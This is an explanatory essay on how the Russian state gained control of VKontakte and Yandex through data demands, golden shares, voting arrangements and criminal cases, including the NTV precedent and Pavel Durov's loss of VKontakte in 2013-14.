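# Russia's takeover of VKontakte and Yandex, and what it implies for AI developers

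## What it means for a state to capture a technology firm

The Russian-language internet grew up around VKontakte and Yandex. VKontakte is a social network that looks and works much like Facebook. Yandex began as a search engine and later added email, maps, news, payments and taxis. Private founders built both companies with private money, and the Russian state has never formally nationalized either, but the founders lost both. VKontakte dismissed Pavel Durov, its chief executive, in April 2014. In July 2024 a consortium of Russian investors bought Yandex's Russian business for about $5.4 billion. Reuters reported that the sale ended foreign ownership of the business. Explaining how the founders lost these companies requires a few terms from company law, one from Russian business slang, and a definition of capture that does not include every sale or regulation a founder dislikes.

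### The two companies

Durov had just finished a philology degree in St Petersburg when he launched VKontakte in the autumn of 2006. A former classmate, Vyacheslav Mirilashvili, borrowed the starting money from his billionaire father. The Mirilashvilis took 70% of the shares between them, Durov 20%, and a third co-founder, Lev Leviev, 10%. Digital Sky Technologies, the investment company that later became Mail.ru Group, bought just under 25% in 2007 and reported holding 32.55% in 2011 (Mail.ru Group, 2011). The site had ten million users by April 2008. East-West Digital News reported comScore figures showing 35.2 million users in Russia alone by May 2011, and a company valuation of $1.5 billion.

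Yandex is older than VKontakte. Arkady Volozh, a mathematician, and Ilya Segalovich, a geophysicist, launched yandex.ru in 1997 after years of work on search software. Their first major backer, the private equity firm Baring Vostok, took a 35.7% stake in 2000, according to Mironenko's *Yandex*, a history of the company written for the news site The Bell. Yandex listed on Nasdaq in May 2011 at a valuation of $8 billion, 500 times its worth in 2000, The Moscow Times (2011) reported. That year, Yandex had 63.3% of Russian search traffic against Google's 23.4%, and its home page reached 76% of the country's internet audience in December, according to its *Form 20-F*, the annual report it filed with American regulators.

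A government might want to control a social network because strangers can use its groups to agree to gather at the same square at the same hour, and because it stores their names, friends and private messages. Yandex's news service ranked stories by algorithm, so a change in the ranking could alter what tens of millions of people read without anyone interfering with a newsroom. Yandex also held sensitive data. Supporters of Alexei Navalny, then a blogger who exposed corruption, donated to his RosPil project through Yandex's payment system, and a record of those payments is a list of his backers. Prestige mattered too. *Yandex Warns of Oligarch Takeover* (Razumovskaya, 2011) quotes President Dmitry Medvedev as saying in January 2011 that having a national search engine was a matter of identity as well as pride.

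A government also needs to be able to coerce a company, and Russia could coerce its own firms more easily than their American rivals. Yandex's parent was a Dutch company with shares listed in New York, but 3,062 of its 3,312 employees worked in Russia at the end of 2011, and most of its systems were there. A foreign parent protects a company's shares but does little to protect employees and systems in Russia. Yandex told investors that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were largely outside the jurisdiction of Russian courts and agencies, while Yandex was not.

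### What counts as capture

A state captures a private firm when effective control passes to the state, or to people who depend on the state, under pressure rather than through a free sale or ordinary regulation. Effective control means, roughly, the power to replace the chief executive and overrule whoever runs the product.

Nationalization is more open than capture because the state, or a company it owns, takes the property outright. Russia broke up and nationalized the oil company Yukos, once worth $40 billion, and most of its assets ended up with Rosneft, then run by an ally of Vladimir Putin. The shareholders at least knew what they had lost and whom to sue, and the European Court of Human Rights awarded them 1.9 billion euros, according to The Moscow Times' *European Top Human Rights Court Rejects Russia's Appeal Over Yukos*. The former owners of a captured firm may have no such act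 to challenge, because on paper they signed an agreement to sell it at a set price.

Ordinary regulation changes what a firm may do without changing who owns it, but the distinction between regulation and capture is not always clear. A 2008 Russian law requires private foreign investors to get approval from a government committee, chaired by the prime minister, before acquiring more than half the votes in a "strategic" company. The law does not list the internet as a strategic industry, but it covers holders of encryption licenses. Yandex's payment subsidiary held some, so Yandex concluded that its Dutch parent was probably a strategic company too. Many countries screen foreign buyers, so a rule like this is not capture in itself. But it gives officials a say over who can buy a company, and whether that leads to capture depends on how they use it.

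Finally, an owner can turn down a commercial takeover. At the end of 2003 Google's founders offered to buy Yandex. Yandex refused and went on competing with Google, and nothing in Mironenko's account suggests that anyone punished it. A rough test for capture is therefore what happens to an owner who refuses. The test misses some captures, because an owner who expects a criminal case may sell before anyone opens one. It can also wrongly suggest capture, because a seller who regrets the price has a reason to claim duress afterwards. The strength of any charge of capture therefore depends a good deal on documents, or on admissions by the side that gained.

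### Data demands, ownership transfers and loyalty requirements

In the Russian cases, pressure took three forms. The first was the data demand, an order or request from a security service or prosecutor for user data, encryption keys, or the removal of users' posts. Police everywhere make such demands, and a warrant for one suspect's messages is routine. The demand becomes a tool of capture when it targets people because of their politics, or when an owner who refuses it loses his company instead of just having to go to court.

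An ownership transfer changes who holds the shares or votes. It can be an ordinary sale, a forced sale, or the creation of new share rights for somebody the government trusts. For the government, a friendly owner has an advantage over repeated data demands because he can appoint managers who will not fight such demands.

A loyalty requirement is a formal or informal condition that owners, managers, staff or products support those in power, or at least do not oppose them. It is the hardest of these pressures to prove, because people rarely write it down and often comply before anyone asks. An editor may drop a story because an official called, or only because the editor expected a call.

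None of the three is enough on its own to count as capture. A firm can hand over data to the state for years while still belonging to its founders, and a shareholder friendly to the government can own a tenth of a company without deciding anything.

### Votes, vetoes and hidden owners

Voting control is the power to decide shareholder votes. It can differ widely from economic interest, which is the share of profits a holder is entitled to. Yandex issued two main classes of stock with the same claim on earnings, but a Class A share carried one vote and a Class B share carried ten. Based on figures from Interfax (2011), Class A would make up 40% of the shares but 6.3% of the votes just after the 2011 listing. The table lists the main holders in February 2012, with voting figures from Yandex's annual report and share percentages calculated from the report's share counts.

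| Holder | Share of all stock | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Baring Vostok funds | 19.1% | 29.9% |
| Arkady Volozh | 12.4% | 22.5% |
| Ilya Segalovich | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| Tiger Global (US fund) | 16.3% | 3.0% |
| All others | 49.6% | 39.9% |

Tiger Global owned more of Yandex than Volozh did but had less than a seventh as many votes. On these figures, a holder of just over 27% of the company, all in Class B shares, could have outvoted everyone else combined. Anyone who wanted control therefore had to deal with a handful of people, because the billions that public investors had put into Class A shares gave them little say in who controlled the company.

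Control of votes can also change without any shares changing hands. Some years later, by Yandex's figures, Class B had shrunk to about 10% of the stock but still carried 52% of the votes. A family trust held Volozh's Class B shares. In July 2022 he irrevocably gave up the right to tell its trustee how to vote them, but the trust kept all the shares.

A golden share has little economic value but lets its holder veto certain decisions. Yandex had one, which it called the priority share, and the state-run bank Sberbank had held it since 2009. Accumulating 25% or more of the stock or the votes, or selling the main Russian subsidiary, required approval from the board and then from Sberbank. The holder of such a share can block every buyer except the one it prefers, which is a valuable power if the present owners ever have to sell. The share does not let its holder appoint a manager or change a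 search result.

The beneficial owner of a stake is the person who ultimately profits from it or controls it, even if someone else's name is on the register. Baring Vostok's stake shows how many layers can separate the registered holder from the beneficial owner. The holder of record was a Dutch company, BC&B Holdings, which was owned by a Cypriot company. Three nominee companies and a firm of Volozh's owned the Cypriot company. The nominees held their shares for several private equity funds, whose manager decided how to vote. The arrangement was not sinister, and outsiders can trace it because Yandex described it in a long footnote in a filing for American regulators.

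A Russian closed-end fund can hide who owns a company, because the law does not require it to disclose its beneficial owners. Mironenko pointed out that the investors named when one such fund, Consortium.First, bought Yandex could be replaced without outsiders knowing. Yandex (2025) later announced that the fund had transferred its shares directly to its participants, and named the larger ones. But one of them, with 16.03%, was listed as "Alexander Chachava's structure", which does not show who else may have money in it.

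### Raiding

Russian businesspeople had a word for forced changes of ownership, *reiderstvo*, well before anyone tried one on an internet company. The word comes from the English "raiding", but the practice is much rougher than American corporate raiding, in which a buyer acquires a badly run company's shares against its managers' wishes. Alexander Settles, a professor at Russia's Higher School of Economics, describes a mix of legal and illegal means, including forced bankruptcies, raids by police or tax inspectors, and sometimes the violent seizure of offices and documents. English speakers in Russia also call these attacks "company captures".

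Raiders involve the state because they need official documents. Knowledge at Wharton's *Hostile Takeovers Russian Style* describes a pattern in which armed men install a fictitious chief executive, police supply fraudulent documents, and a bribed judge validates them. Such violence became less common after the mid-1990s, and raiders could use a criminal case to take a company more quietly. The Evroset case, described in Baltic Worlds (2013), is typical in mixing a real crime with a raid. A mid-level manager stole from the company, and in 2003 its top managers had him kidnapped. Raiders used the kidnapping as a pretext for a case against Evroset's owner, who sold at a discount to people linked to the raiders and emigrated to Britain.

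Nobody has a good count of how common corporate raiding is in Russia. Russian statistics include it in the broader category of "economic crimes". A more basic problem, according to *Corporate Raiding in Russia*, a paper from the London defense institute RUSI, is that the agencies that investigate raiding often take part in it. The paper also warns that officials and competitors use false accusations of raiding as a weapon, so an accusation alone is weak evidence that raiding took place.

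Raiding and capture use the same tools, but not always for the same purpose. *The Rise of Reiderstvo* (2024), from TraCCC, a research center on crime and corruption at George Mason University, stresses that raiders seek quick profit, selling off the assets and laundering the proceeds. A government that captures a television channel or a search engine usually wants it to keep running.

### The precedent: NTV, 2000 to 2001

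The clearest early case concerned NTV, a popular private television channel owned by Media-Most, a holding company in which Vladimir Gusinsky had a majority stake. The facts are unusually firm because they come from a European Court of Human Rights judgment, *Case of Gusinskiy v. Russia* (2004), and the Russian government did not dispute the important ones.

In 2000 Media-Most was in a dispute over its debts to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas monopoly. After Gazprom broke off talks, prosecutors and the Federal Security Service searched Media-Most's Moscow offices. On June 13 prosecutors called Gusinsky in as a witness in another case, arrested him on suspicion of fraud over a different broadcasting company, and held him for three days in Butyrka prison. While he was there, the acting press minister, Mikhail Lesin, offered to drop the charges if he sold Media-Most to Gazprom at a price Gazprom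 would set.

Gusinsky signed on July 20. An annex to the sale contract made the deal conditional on the end of his prosecution and on his freedom to leave the country. It also included a loyalty requirement, under which Media-Most's shareholders and executives had to renounce public statements that would discredit state institutions. The minister himself signed the annex. Six days later the investigator closed the case, citing, among other reasons, Gusinsky's "sincere repentance" and his voluntary transfer of Media-Most shares to a state-controlled company. Gusinsky left Russia the same day.

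With Gusinsky abroad, Media-Most refused to honor the agreement, saying he had signed it under duress. In September, on an application from Gazprom, the same investigator opened a new fraud case, this time over Media-Most's loans. Spanish police arrested Gusinsky on a Russian warrant in December. A Spanish court refused to extradite him. It listed oddities in the case, including a signature on the annex that did not look like Gusinsky's and that he attributed to a member of the Russian government.

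None of this saved the channel. Gazprom already owned 46% of NTV and took over its board in April 2001. In May a Moscow court awarded it a further 19%, which Media-Most had pledged as collateral for a $262 million loan, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Gazprom Formally Wins Controlling Stake in NTV*. Gazprom also closed Media-Most's daily newspaper and fired the staff of its news magazine, PBS (2001) reported. By July Gazprom had effective control of the rest of Media-Most, including the radio station Ekho Moskvy, the Jamestown Foundation wrote.

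A criminal charge can have some substance and still be used to capture a company. Media-Most did owe the money, and creditors ordinarily call in collateral. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the evidence could have persuaded an objective observer that Gusinsky might have committed the fraud. It still ruled unanimously against Russia, because his detention was unlawful and had served a purpose besides investigating a crime. The judges held that prosecution does not exist to be part of "commercial bargaining strategies". The timing revealed that purpose, since prosecutors dropped the charge when the shares were transferred and brought a new one when they were not.

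The judges awarded Gusinsky 88,000 euros for legal costs. He had also asked for 87 cents for his distress, but they decided that their finding in his favor was enough compensation. The case included no claim for the return of NTV, which Gazprom had by then run for three years.

In its annual report for 2011, Yandex warned shareholders that some Russian broadcasters had faced what looked like politically motivated attempts to change who controlled them, and that a prominent company like itself could be next. In its prospectus a year earlier, it had also warned about well-connected "oligarchs". An analyst at the bank UralSib did not take this seriously, telling Razumovskaya that "even aliens could be put on the risks list."

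## 2008 to 2012: the first approaches to Yandex and VKontakte

For most of the 2000s the Kremlin concentrated on television and left the internet largely alone. In 2006 Timur Aitov, a director at the software firm RBC Soft, called Yandex, Mail.ru and the portal Rambler the "three buttons" of the Russian internet. He argued that foreign intelligence services could control all three through Western investors, and urged the state to take over the key positions. *How the Kremlin Subjugated Yandex* (Marin, 2023) describes how Mail.ru and Rambler ended up with owners closer to the government. In 2008 Digital Sky Technologies, which already held a stake in VKontakte, raised its holding in Mail.ru to 50.55% and sold about a third of its own equity to Alisher Usmanov, a metals billionaire who also owned the newspaper publisher Kommersant. Yandex stayed independent and was about to sell shares in New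 York.

### The planned listing and Usmanov's bid

Yandex spent early 2008 preparing to list on Nasdaq. According to a report by the news site RBK that Mironenko quotes, officials privately told the founders that Yandex was a good company and important to the country, but that it had the "wrong" shareholders, meaning Western ones. A listing would bring in more of them. Officials also worried that the foreign funds would eventually want to sell, and that nobody knew who would then get the company. This worry was reasonable, since private equity funds buy companies in order to sell them.

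Usmanov approached Yandex that summer about buying a stake. Razumovskaya put the stake he wanted at 10%, while The Next Web's *Russian mining and publishing billionaire goes after a stake in Yandex* (2008) gave a range of 10% to 20%, which he would buy partly from the founders and partly in the listing. At $5 billion, the highest valuation circulating at the time, a 20% stake would have cost him $1 billion and left him a minority shareholder.

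The Next Web speculated at the time that the government might have encouraged Usmanov's approach to Yandex. *Yandex Is Safe for Now, but Kremlin Compromise Is Fragile* (Stanovaya, 2019), an opinion piece, states that he was acting under Putin's supervision, but offers no evidence. The two men's own recollections are vaguer. Volozh said in 2014 that the company's growth had alarmed the state, and that in such a situation someone is always nearby, whispering that the founders cannot be trusted and that "we are the good guys". Usmanov told Forbes in 2012 that Volozh had been scared "for some reason", and attributed this to his own energy.

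Yandex's shareholders turned Usmanov down. None of these accounts mentions a criminal case or police search afterwards, of the kind Gusinsky had faced eight years earlier. Judged by what happened after the owners refused, the episode does not look like an attempted capture, although they plainly felt they had to do more than refuse.

### Surkov's visit

In August 2008 Russia fought a short war with Georgia, and the presidential administration was unhappy with online coverage of it. Vladislav Surkov, the administration's first deputy chief of staff, visited Yandex's headquarters to ask how its news service worked.

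*Toxic assets* (Reiter, 2022) includes the fullest account, from Lev Gershenzon, a former head of Yandex.News. He remembered a meeting with Surkov and Konstantin Kostin, a deputy head of the administration's internal policy department. They asked Yandex to show only stories from Kremlin-approved sources on its home page. Surkov called several outlets, including Georgian ones, "enemies". The officials also wanted access to the home page's interface "in the event of war".

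Yandex.News originally gathered stories from some 6,000 sources, and an algorithm picked the top five. A list of approved sources would have kept unwelcome outlets out of the top five, while Yandex could have left the algorithm unchanged and still described the ranking as automatic. Access to the interface would have let officials bypass the algorithm and put up whatever they liked. Yandex's managers talked their way out of both requests. Gershenzon is one witness speaking years later, but his account is easier to believe because other former employees told Reiter that officials made much the same requests again in 2015.

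Volozh responded by enlisting Alexander Voloshin as a go-between. Voloshin had run the presidential administration under Boris Yeltsin and could expect a hearing there. Yandex did not have to give up any shares or votes, but because Voloshin could only persuade officials, the arrangement gave the company no legal protection.

Yandex, meanwhile, had delayed its listing. The Next Web's *Yandex delays Nasdaq IPO till "next year"* (2008) linked the delay to investors' worries about the Georgian war, and later reports blamed the financial crisis. Either would have been enough to delay the listing without the Kremlin's involvement.

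### The golden share of 2009

That autumn the Russian antitrust regulator stopped Google from buying Begun, an advertising company that belonged to Rambler. Officials privately told people close to the deal that they did not want Google to control a major local firm. Yandex had also campaigned against the sale, because the deal would have switched Rambler's search page to Google. Yandex had therefore just benefited from official suspicion of foreign owners, as well as suffering from it.

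The rules remained unclear. In April 2009 President Medvedev said that foreign investment in search engines and social networks was inevitable, but that the state had to watch it for security reasons. Russia's law on foreign investment did not clearly cover such companies, so officials could block a sensitive deal on a technicality, as industry figures complained in IksMedia's *Russian Web firm seeks to protect control* (2009). This was awkward for a company that wanted to go public, because it could not describe an unwritten rule in its prospectus. Volozh said that he wanted "a transparent scheme we can explain to shareholders."

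Yandex (2009) announced the scheme on September 23. State-run Sberbank paid one euro for the golden share, which let it block any single holder, or group of related holders, from building a stake above 25%. Sberbank got no board seat and no say in operations, and it needed the board's consent to transfer the share. Four unrelated buyers could have taken 20% each without triggering the veto. The veto also didn't help Yandex when an official wanted a story off the home page or a security service wanted a customer's records.

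The ten-vote Class B shares, which every existing shareholder had received in 2008, protected the founders more than the golden share did. Whenever a Class B share passed to a new holder, it automatically became a one-vote Class A share. In September 2009 Yandex had a little over 270 million Class B shares and almost 30 million Class A. A buyer who acquired 75 million Class B shares, a quarter of the company, would have ended up with less than 4% of the votes. To outvote everyone else, the buyer would have needed more than 80% of the company.

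The veto was set at 25% partly because a well-connected holder of a quarter of the stock could have pressured the other owners even without many votes. But institutional investors owned about 60% of Yandex at the time, so I think the share was probably there mostly to satisfy the government, which cared about who might buy out the Western funds.

Both sides could present the deal as a success. A source close to the shareholders said in The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Acquires Priority Share in Yandex* that it would save Yandex from hostile takeovers and guarantee that no co-investor would be at odds with the government. An official familiar with the terms said that Sberbank would act as the state's de facto representative and keep foreigners from gaining control. The state got this without passing a law or paying for a stake, and Yandex got to choose who would hold the share. Elena Ivashentseva,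 a Baring Vostok partner on Yandex's board, said that the company had looked for a holder that was government-controlled, publicly traded and free of interests in the internet or media. The last condition ruled out a holder that might want Yandex for itself, and Sberbank met it, at least in 2009.

People still disagree about how voluntary this was. Yandex's spokesman said that giving the share to a state bank was the company's own idea, and The Bell's *State-owned Sberbank in bid to take controlling stake in Yandex* also describes it as Yandex's idea, intended as a defense against Usmanov. Stanovaya writes that Yandex was "forced" to sell. These accounts are compatible if Yandex designed the concession but would not have made one without pressure, and the order of events in 2008 and 2009 fits that reading. The same people went on running the company and could still outvote any newcomer, so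 this was not capture. Marin nevertheless calls it the first time Yandex really depended on the Kremlin. The arrangement held for ten years, until the state obtained a stronger golden share in 2019.

### The listing and the Navalny donors

Yandex finally listed on May 24, 2011. It sold 52 million shares at $25 and raised $1.3 billion, the largest internet listing since Google's in 2004, according to Renaissance Capital's *Russian search engine Yandex jumps 55 percent in NASDAQ debut* (2011). Existing shareholders sold about 70% of those shares, based on figures in Yandex's (2011) pricing notice. Early investors were cashing out, as officials had feared in 2008, but they sold one-vote shares to the public, and no single buyer gained control.

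Three weeks before the listing, Yandex admitted giving the Federal Security Service, the FSB, information about people who had donated to Alexei Navalny. His RosPil project, which looked for rigged state tenders, had opened in February and raised about 6 million rubles ($218,000) in public donations through the payment service Yandex.Money. In mid-April, strangers who said they were journalists began phoning some donors to ask why they had given money. *Navalny Donors Fret About FSB 'Leak'* (Bratersky, 2011) reported that at least three bloggers said the caller knew confidential details of their payments. One of the bloggers traced the number to the VKontakte page of a member of Nashi, a pro-Kremlin youth movement.

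A Yandex spokeswoman said that the law obliged the company to comply. Its chief editor, Yelena Kolmanovskaya, told the radio station Ekho Moskvy that the company shared its users' outrage, according to AFP's *Yandex divulges info on Russian anti-corruption crusader* (2011). She said that its lawyers would look into what it could do. KHPG's *Yandex admits informing on clients to the Russian Security Service* (2011), a Ukrainian human rights group's summary of press reports, quotes her as saying that the requests concerned Navalny's account and "around 100 people".

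Navalny believed that the FSB had passed the data to Nashi. The calls and the phone number make that plausible but do not prove it, and neither organization had commented when Bratersky wrote. AFP placed the FSB's request after Yandex published its prospectus in late April, but the calls had started by the middle of that month. If the callers got their information from the FSB, the request must have come earlier than AFP reported.

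The FSB demanded data on people who shared a political cause, and neither it nor Yandex explained what crime the demand concerned. The FSB obtained the data without any change in Yandex's ownership, and neither the ten-vote shares nor the golden share prevented this.

The donors' records remained politically useful. In May 2012 Ilya Kostunov, a pro-Kremlin member of parliament, cited documents that supposedly showed Navalny's money coming from only a few sources. The Moscow Times (2012) reported that he refused to publish them and that a Yandex.Money spokeswoman dismissed them as "rumors and fantasies". That same year Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, bought 75% of Yandex.Money, the service that Navalny's supporters had used. There is no sign that anyone forced the sale.

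### Durov's refusal

In December 2011, crowds protested against the conduct of that month's parliamentary election, and people used opposition groups on VKontakte to organize. The FSB asked VKontakte to close some of these groups. Durov publicly refused and posted a picture of a dog in a hoodie with its tongue out. Police then came to his home in St Petersburg, but he did not answer the door and they left after about an hour.

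The FSB demanded different things of Yandex and VKontakte, so Durov's refusal does not by itself show that he was braver than Yandex. The FSB wanted Yandex to hand over records, which a company can do without its users noticing; the Navalny donors found out because strangers phoned them. It wanted VKontakte to close groups, and their members would have noticed at once. Durov therefore gained goodwill among his users by refusing and would have lost some by agreeing. Yandex was also weeks away from selling shares to American investors, and an open fight with the FSB could have wrecked the sale, whereas Durov had no listing to protect.

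His refusal did not immediately cost him the company. Five months later, in fact, his position there became stronger.

### The 2012 voting agreement

Mail.ru Group, formerly Digital Sky Technologies, had wanted to take over VKontakte for some time. Durov had replied with a photograph of himself raising his middle finger, which he called his official response. In May 2012 Mail.ru instead gave him the right to vote its shares. Mail.ru owned 39.9% of VKontakte and Durov owned 12%, according to The Moscow Times' *Durov Sells VKontakte Stake to Usmanov Ally*, so he could now cast 51.9% of the votes.

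Durov's two co-founders owned almost all the remaining shares, about 48%, so the agreement let him outvote them. It protected him much less against Mail.ru, which kept its shares and supplied more than three quarters of his votes. Usmanov, whom Yandex had turned away in 2008, part-owned Mail.ru. Volozh had far fewer votes at Yandex (19.77% when it listed, according to Interfax), but they came from his own stake.

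### How safe the companies looked

Investors knew about the risks at Yandex. Before the listing, a column in The Moscow Times (2011) noted that Yandex was offering its shares at 30 to 34 times expected earnings, while the Chinese search company Baidu traded at 56 times, and attributed most of the gap to "Russia risk". Yandex raised its price before the sale, and the shares rose 55.4% on their first day. Together, these increases imply a multiple of nearly 60, about the same as Baidu's. The Moscow Times observed that neither the warnings about oligarchs nor the FSB's demand for donor data seemed to put buyers off. But one day's trading in a heated market is weak evidence of what investors believed about the Kremlin, since LinkedIn's shares had also more than doubled on their debut that same month.

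VKontakte's shares were not publicly traded, so they had no comparable market price. Its founder, Pavel Durov, looked safer than Volozh. He had defied the FSB and kept his job, and he controlled a majority of the votes, though he would lose that majority within two years. After handing Durov its votes, Mail.ru said it still wanted to own a larger share of the company.

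## 2013 to 2014: how Pavel Durov lost VKontakte

At the start of 2013 Durov owned 12% of VKontakte but controlled 52% of the votes, mostly because Mail.ru let him vote its shares. By September 2014 he had sold his shares, lost his job and left Russia, and Mail.ru owned the whole company. Durov blamed the FSB, Usmanov and Igor Sechin, a longtime aide of Putin's who ran the state oil company Rosneft. The investment fund he had quarreled with called him a dishonest manager posing as a dissident. Documents support parts of both accounts, but for several of the most important points the only evidence is what someone has said.

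### The traffic case

Durov's troubles that spring began on March 27, when the investigative newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* published emails that he and his former spokesman, Vladislav Tsyplukhin, had supposedly sent to Surkov. In the one attributed to Durov, the writer told Surkov that VKontakte had for years been giving the FSB phone numbers and other details of thousands of users. If Durov wrote it, his public defiance in December 2011 was largely for show. The blogger Anton Nosik doubted that he had. According to the citizen-media site Global Voices (2013), the paper had printed the email as an image, without the digital signature that would have identified the sender, and did not explain where it came from. A second batch of emails did carry signatures, and Tsyplukhin admitted they were real, but none were Durov's.

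On April 5 a driver in St Petersburg tried to change lanes, disobeyed a traffic officer and hit him with a white Mercedes. The driver ran off while his bodyguard stayed behind to prevent a chase. The car was registered to Ilya Perekopsky, VKontakte's vice president. The officer had minor injuries, and a local news site reported that the officer had picked Durov out of a police lineup, according to Winning's *UCP Buys 48% of Vkontakte Amid Raids* (2013). Durov denied being the driver, and his spokesman said Durov didn't own a car. On April 16 investigators searched VKontakte's headquarters and Durov's home. They called him only a witness, although the driver could face up to five years in prison. Durov ignored two summonses and stayed abroad.

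A dashboard camera filmed the collision, so it did happen. Searching the company's headquarters over a minor injury looks heavy-handed, though the car did belong to one of its executives. The end of the case is harder to explain. In early June the police extended the investigation by a month, then closed it two days later. They concluded that Durov was the driver but had not acted maliciously, and reduced the charge to a misdemeanor, according to Global Voices' *Pavel Durov, Founder of Russia's #1 Social Network, Is Not Going to* (2013).

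While abroad, Durov wrote to his biographer, Kononov, that his return depended on Usmanov's efforts, according to *Putin told me, 'If you want to do this kind of business'*, a chapter of the biography. *VKontakte Founder Sighted at SPIEF Event* (The Moscow Times, 2013) reported that two weeks after the case closed, Durov made his first public appearance since the collision, at a St Petersburg party for MegaFon, the mobile operator Usmanov controlled. None of this proves that Usmanov got the charge reduced, but Durov evidently believed he needed Usmanov for more than his votes.

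### UCP buys 48%

The day after the searches, United Capital Partners (UCP), a private investment fund in Moscow, announced that it was buying 48% of VKontakte, about 40% from the Mirilashvili family and 8% from Leviev. UCP's head, Ilya Sherbovich, sat on Rosneft's board, and the timing made many people suspect that the searches and the purchase were a single operation. In Pakhomova's *What next for social networking site VKontakte* (2013), the blogger Elia Kabanov compared it to the takeovers of NTV and Yukos.

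But if the police meant to force a sale, Durov was the wrong target, because the sellers were Mirilashvili and Leviev, who had wanted to cash out for a long time. Mail.ru had tried to buy their shares in 2011, and an investor named Konstantin Malofeev had apparently tried in 2012. Pakhomova reported that UCP's deal followed months of negotiation. Sherbovich said in a television interview, summarized by FinancePlus, that the parties had agreed on it long before the criminal case began, and that he hoped Durov would go on running the company. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the eleven days between the collision and the searches would also have been a surprisingly short time to arrange the purchase of nearly half of a company worth billions.

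The other shareholders had reason to object, because VKontakte's owners had agreed that anyone selling shares must offer them to the existing owners first. A source close to the shareholders told Interfax that Mirilashvili and Leviev had not yet done so. UCP got around the rule by buying the two companies that held the shares, Blesmir and Palagon, instead of the shares themselves. Kononov attributes this loophole to the contract that Yuri Milner, a founder of Digital Sky Technologies, had made with VKontakte. UCP later confirmed the structure of the purchase in a press release, *Pavel Durov Flees Lawsuits, not Politics, Claims UCP* (2014), which is the fullest statement of its side. It added that Durov had sold his own stake in the same way, and that nobody had challenged the 2013 purchase for almost a year.

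UCP did not disclose what it paid. Interfax's *UCP closes deal to buy 48% of Vkontakte from Mirilashvili, Leviev* (2013) estimated the price at between $0.96 billion and $1.32 billion. The lower figure is 48% of the $2 billion at which analysts valued the company, and the higher is 48% of the $2.75 billion its owners had in mind when they negotiated with Mail.ru. Global Voices mentioned a rumored price of about $700 million, which would value all of VKontakte at $1.46 billion, slightly less than Renaissance Capital's top estimate in 2010. A price that low might suggest that the sellers were under pressure, while one in Interfax's range would look like an ordinary deal.

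UCP had not bought a majority. Durov could still cast 51.99% of the votes as long as Mail.ru let him vote its shares. Business Insider's *The founder of 'Russia's Facebook' explains how the Kremlin took his company* quotes him as saying that he "had no power within the company" after the sale, which is an exaggeration given his voting share. But the sale did replace two co-founders who mostly wanted to cash out with a large shareholder that was soon fighting him.

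### The quarrel over Telegram

In August 2013 Durov and his brother Nikolai, VKontakte's chief technology officer, launched Telegram, a messaging app that could encrypt conversations. Durov was still VKontakte's chief executive, and UCP argued that he had built a competitor with the company's money and staff.

According to UCP's press release, VKontakte held a contest in March 2012 to design a mobile messenger and paid the winners more than 3 million rubles. The winners soon joined Telegram, as did VKontakte's leading developer, its leading designer and several of the people who ran its servers. UCP also accused Durov of embezzlement, saying that VKontakte had paid about $2.5 million too much to a data center he secretly owned, and that he had drawn $6 million in salary over three years, ten times what he was allowed.

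On April 4, 2014, UCP sued Durov and Mail.ru in the British Virgin Islands, where VKontakte's holding company was registered, demanding that Telegram become VKontakte's property. UCP had also bought three American companies connected to Telegram from their formal owner, Axel Neff, a former VKontakte employee. Durov responded on April 30 with a suit in New York, accusing UCP, Neff and Perekopsky of fraud and extortion. He said he had financed the project himself and that Neff and Perekopsky had received $4.8 million from him, according to East-West Digital News' *Durov's Telegram steps on the Facebook rake* (2014).

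Alexander Bolomatov, a Moscow lawyer quoted in YUST's *VKontakte shareholders exchange lawsuits* (2014), thought UCP would struggle to win but could use the case to freeze Durov's property and pressure him. No court decided who was right. But a chief executive who launches a messenger with his employer's former staff has a conflict of interest, and UCP would have had grounds for complaint in any country.

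Usmanov's camp sided with Durov on this question. His holding company, USM, said UCP had proposed that they take Telegram from Durov together, and that USM had refused because this would be immoral and illegal. Mail.ru's subsidiary also went to arbitration in London to overturn UCP's purchase of the 48%, arguing that the sellers had ignored the other shareholders' right to buy first. So in early April 2014 Durov and Mail.ru still seemed to be allies.

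### The Euromaidan letter and the sale to Tavrin

By then Durov had sold his shares to Usmanov's side. At different times, he has attributed the sale to his dislike of possessions, an FSB letter and a conversation with Putin.

By Kononov's account, Usmanov took Durov to the Kremlin in the autumn of 2013 for a meeting between Putin and leading businessmen. Durov told Kononov that Sergei Chemezov, the head of the state industrial corporation Rostec, pointed out the director of a cryptography institute and told Durov to give that man the keys to Telegram's protocol. Putin then lectured Durov about pornography and pirated films on VKontakte. Kononov writes that Durov took this as a clear signal and quickly sold his stake, but Kononov also admits that he did not fully believe Durov's story of the meeting. Putin confirmed in 2024 that he had once met Durov at the Kremlin, but remembered only that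 Durov had told him about his plans.

The letter concerned Ukraine. The Euromaidan protests against President Viktor Yanukovych began in Kyiv in November 2013, and many of the organizers used VKontakte. Durov says that on December 13 the FSB demanded the organizers' personal data. He published a copy of the demand four months later. East-West Digital News' *Vkontakte founder forced to resign after revealing anti-Maidan pressure from FSB* (2014) reported that it was two pages long and listed 39 organizations and individuals, whereas Institutional Investor's *Kremlin Leans on Russian Zuckerberg for Ukraine Secrets* mentions 18 online groups. The FSB wanted to identify people organizing political protests in another country, which made this far from a routine police request.

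The letter could in principle be a forgery, as KHPG cautioned in *Russia's FSB demand personal data about EuroMaidan activists* (2014). The best evidence that it is genuine comes from Durov's opponents. UCP was accusing him of embezzlement at the time and would have gained a great deal by exposing a fake. Instead, it complained that he had hidden the letters from the board for months, and agreed that such requests put VKontakte in a difficult position. But because the board had not known about the letters, UCP could not confirm that Durov refused the FSB's demand, and the only evidence that he did is his own account.

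Durov sold his 12% stake in December 2013 to Ivan Tavrin, MegaFon's chief executive, and announced the sale in late January 2014. According to The Moscow Times, he said the sale would hardly affect how VKontakte was run, because the board listened to him as the network's creator, not as a shareholder. He said he sold because he wanted to be free of worldly possessions. Global Voices' *Censorship by Litigation in Russia* points out that he did not bring up the FSB until April 16. UCP, which had sued him twelve days earlier, called his new explanation a "political smokescreen."

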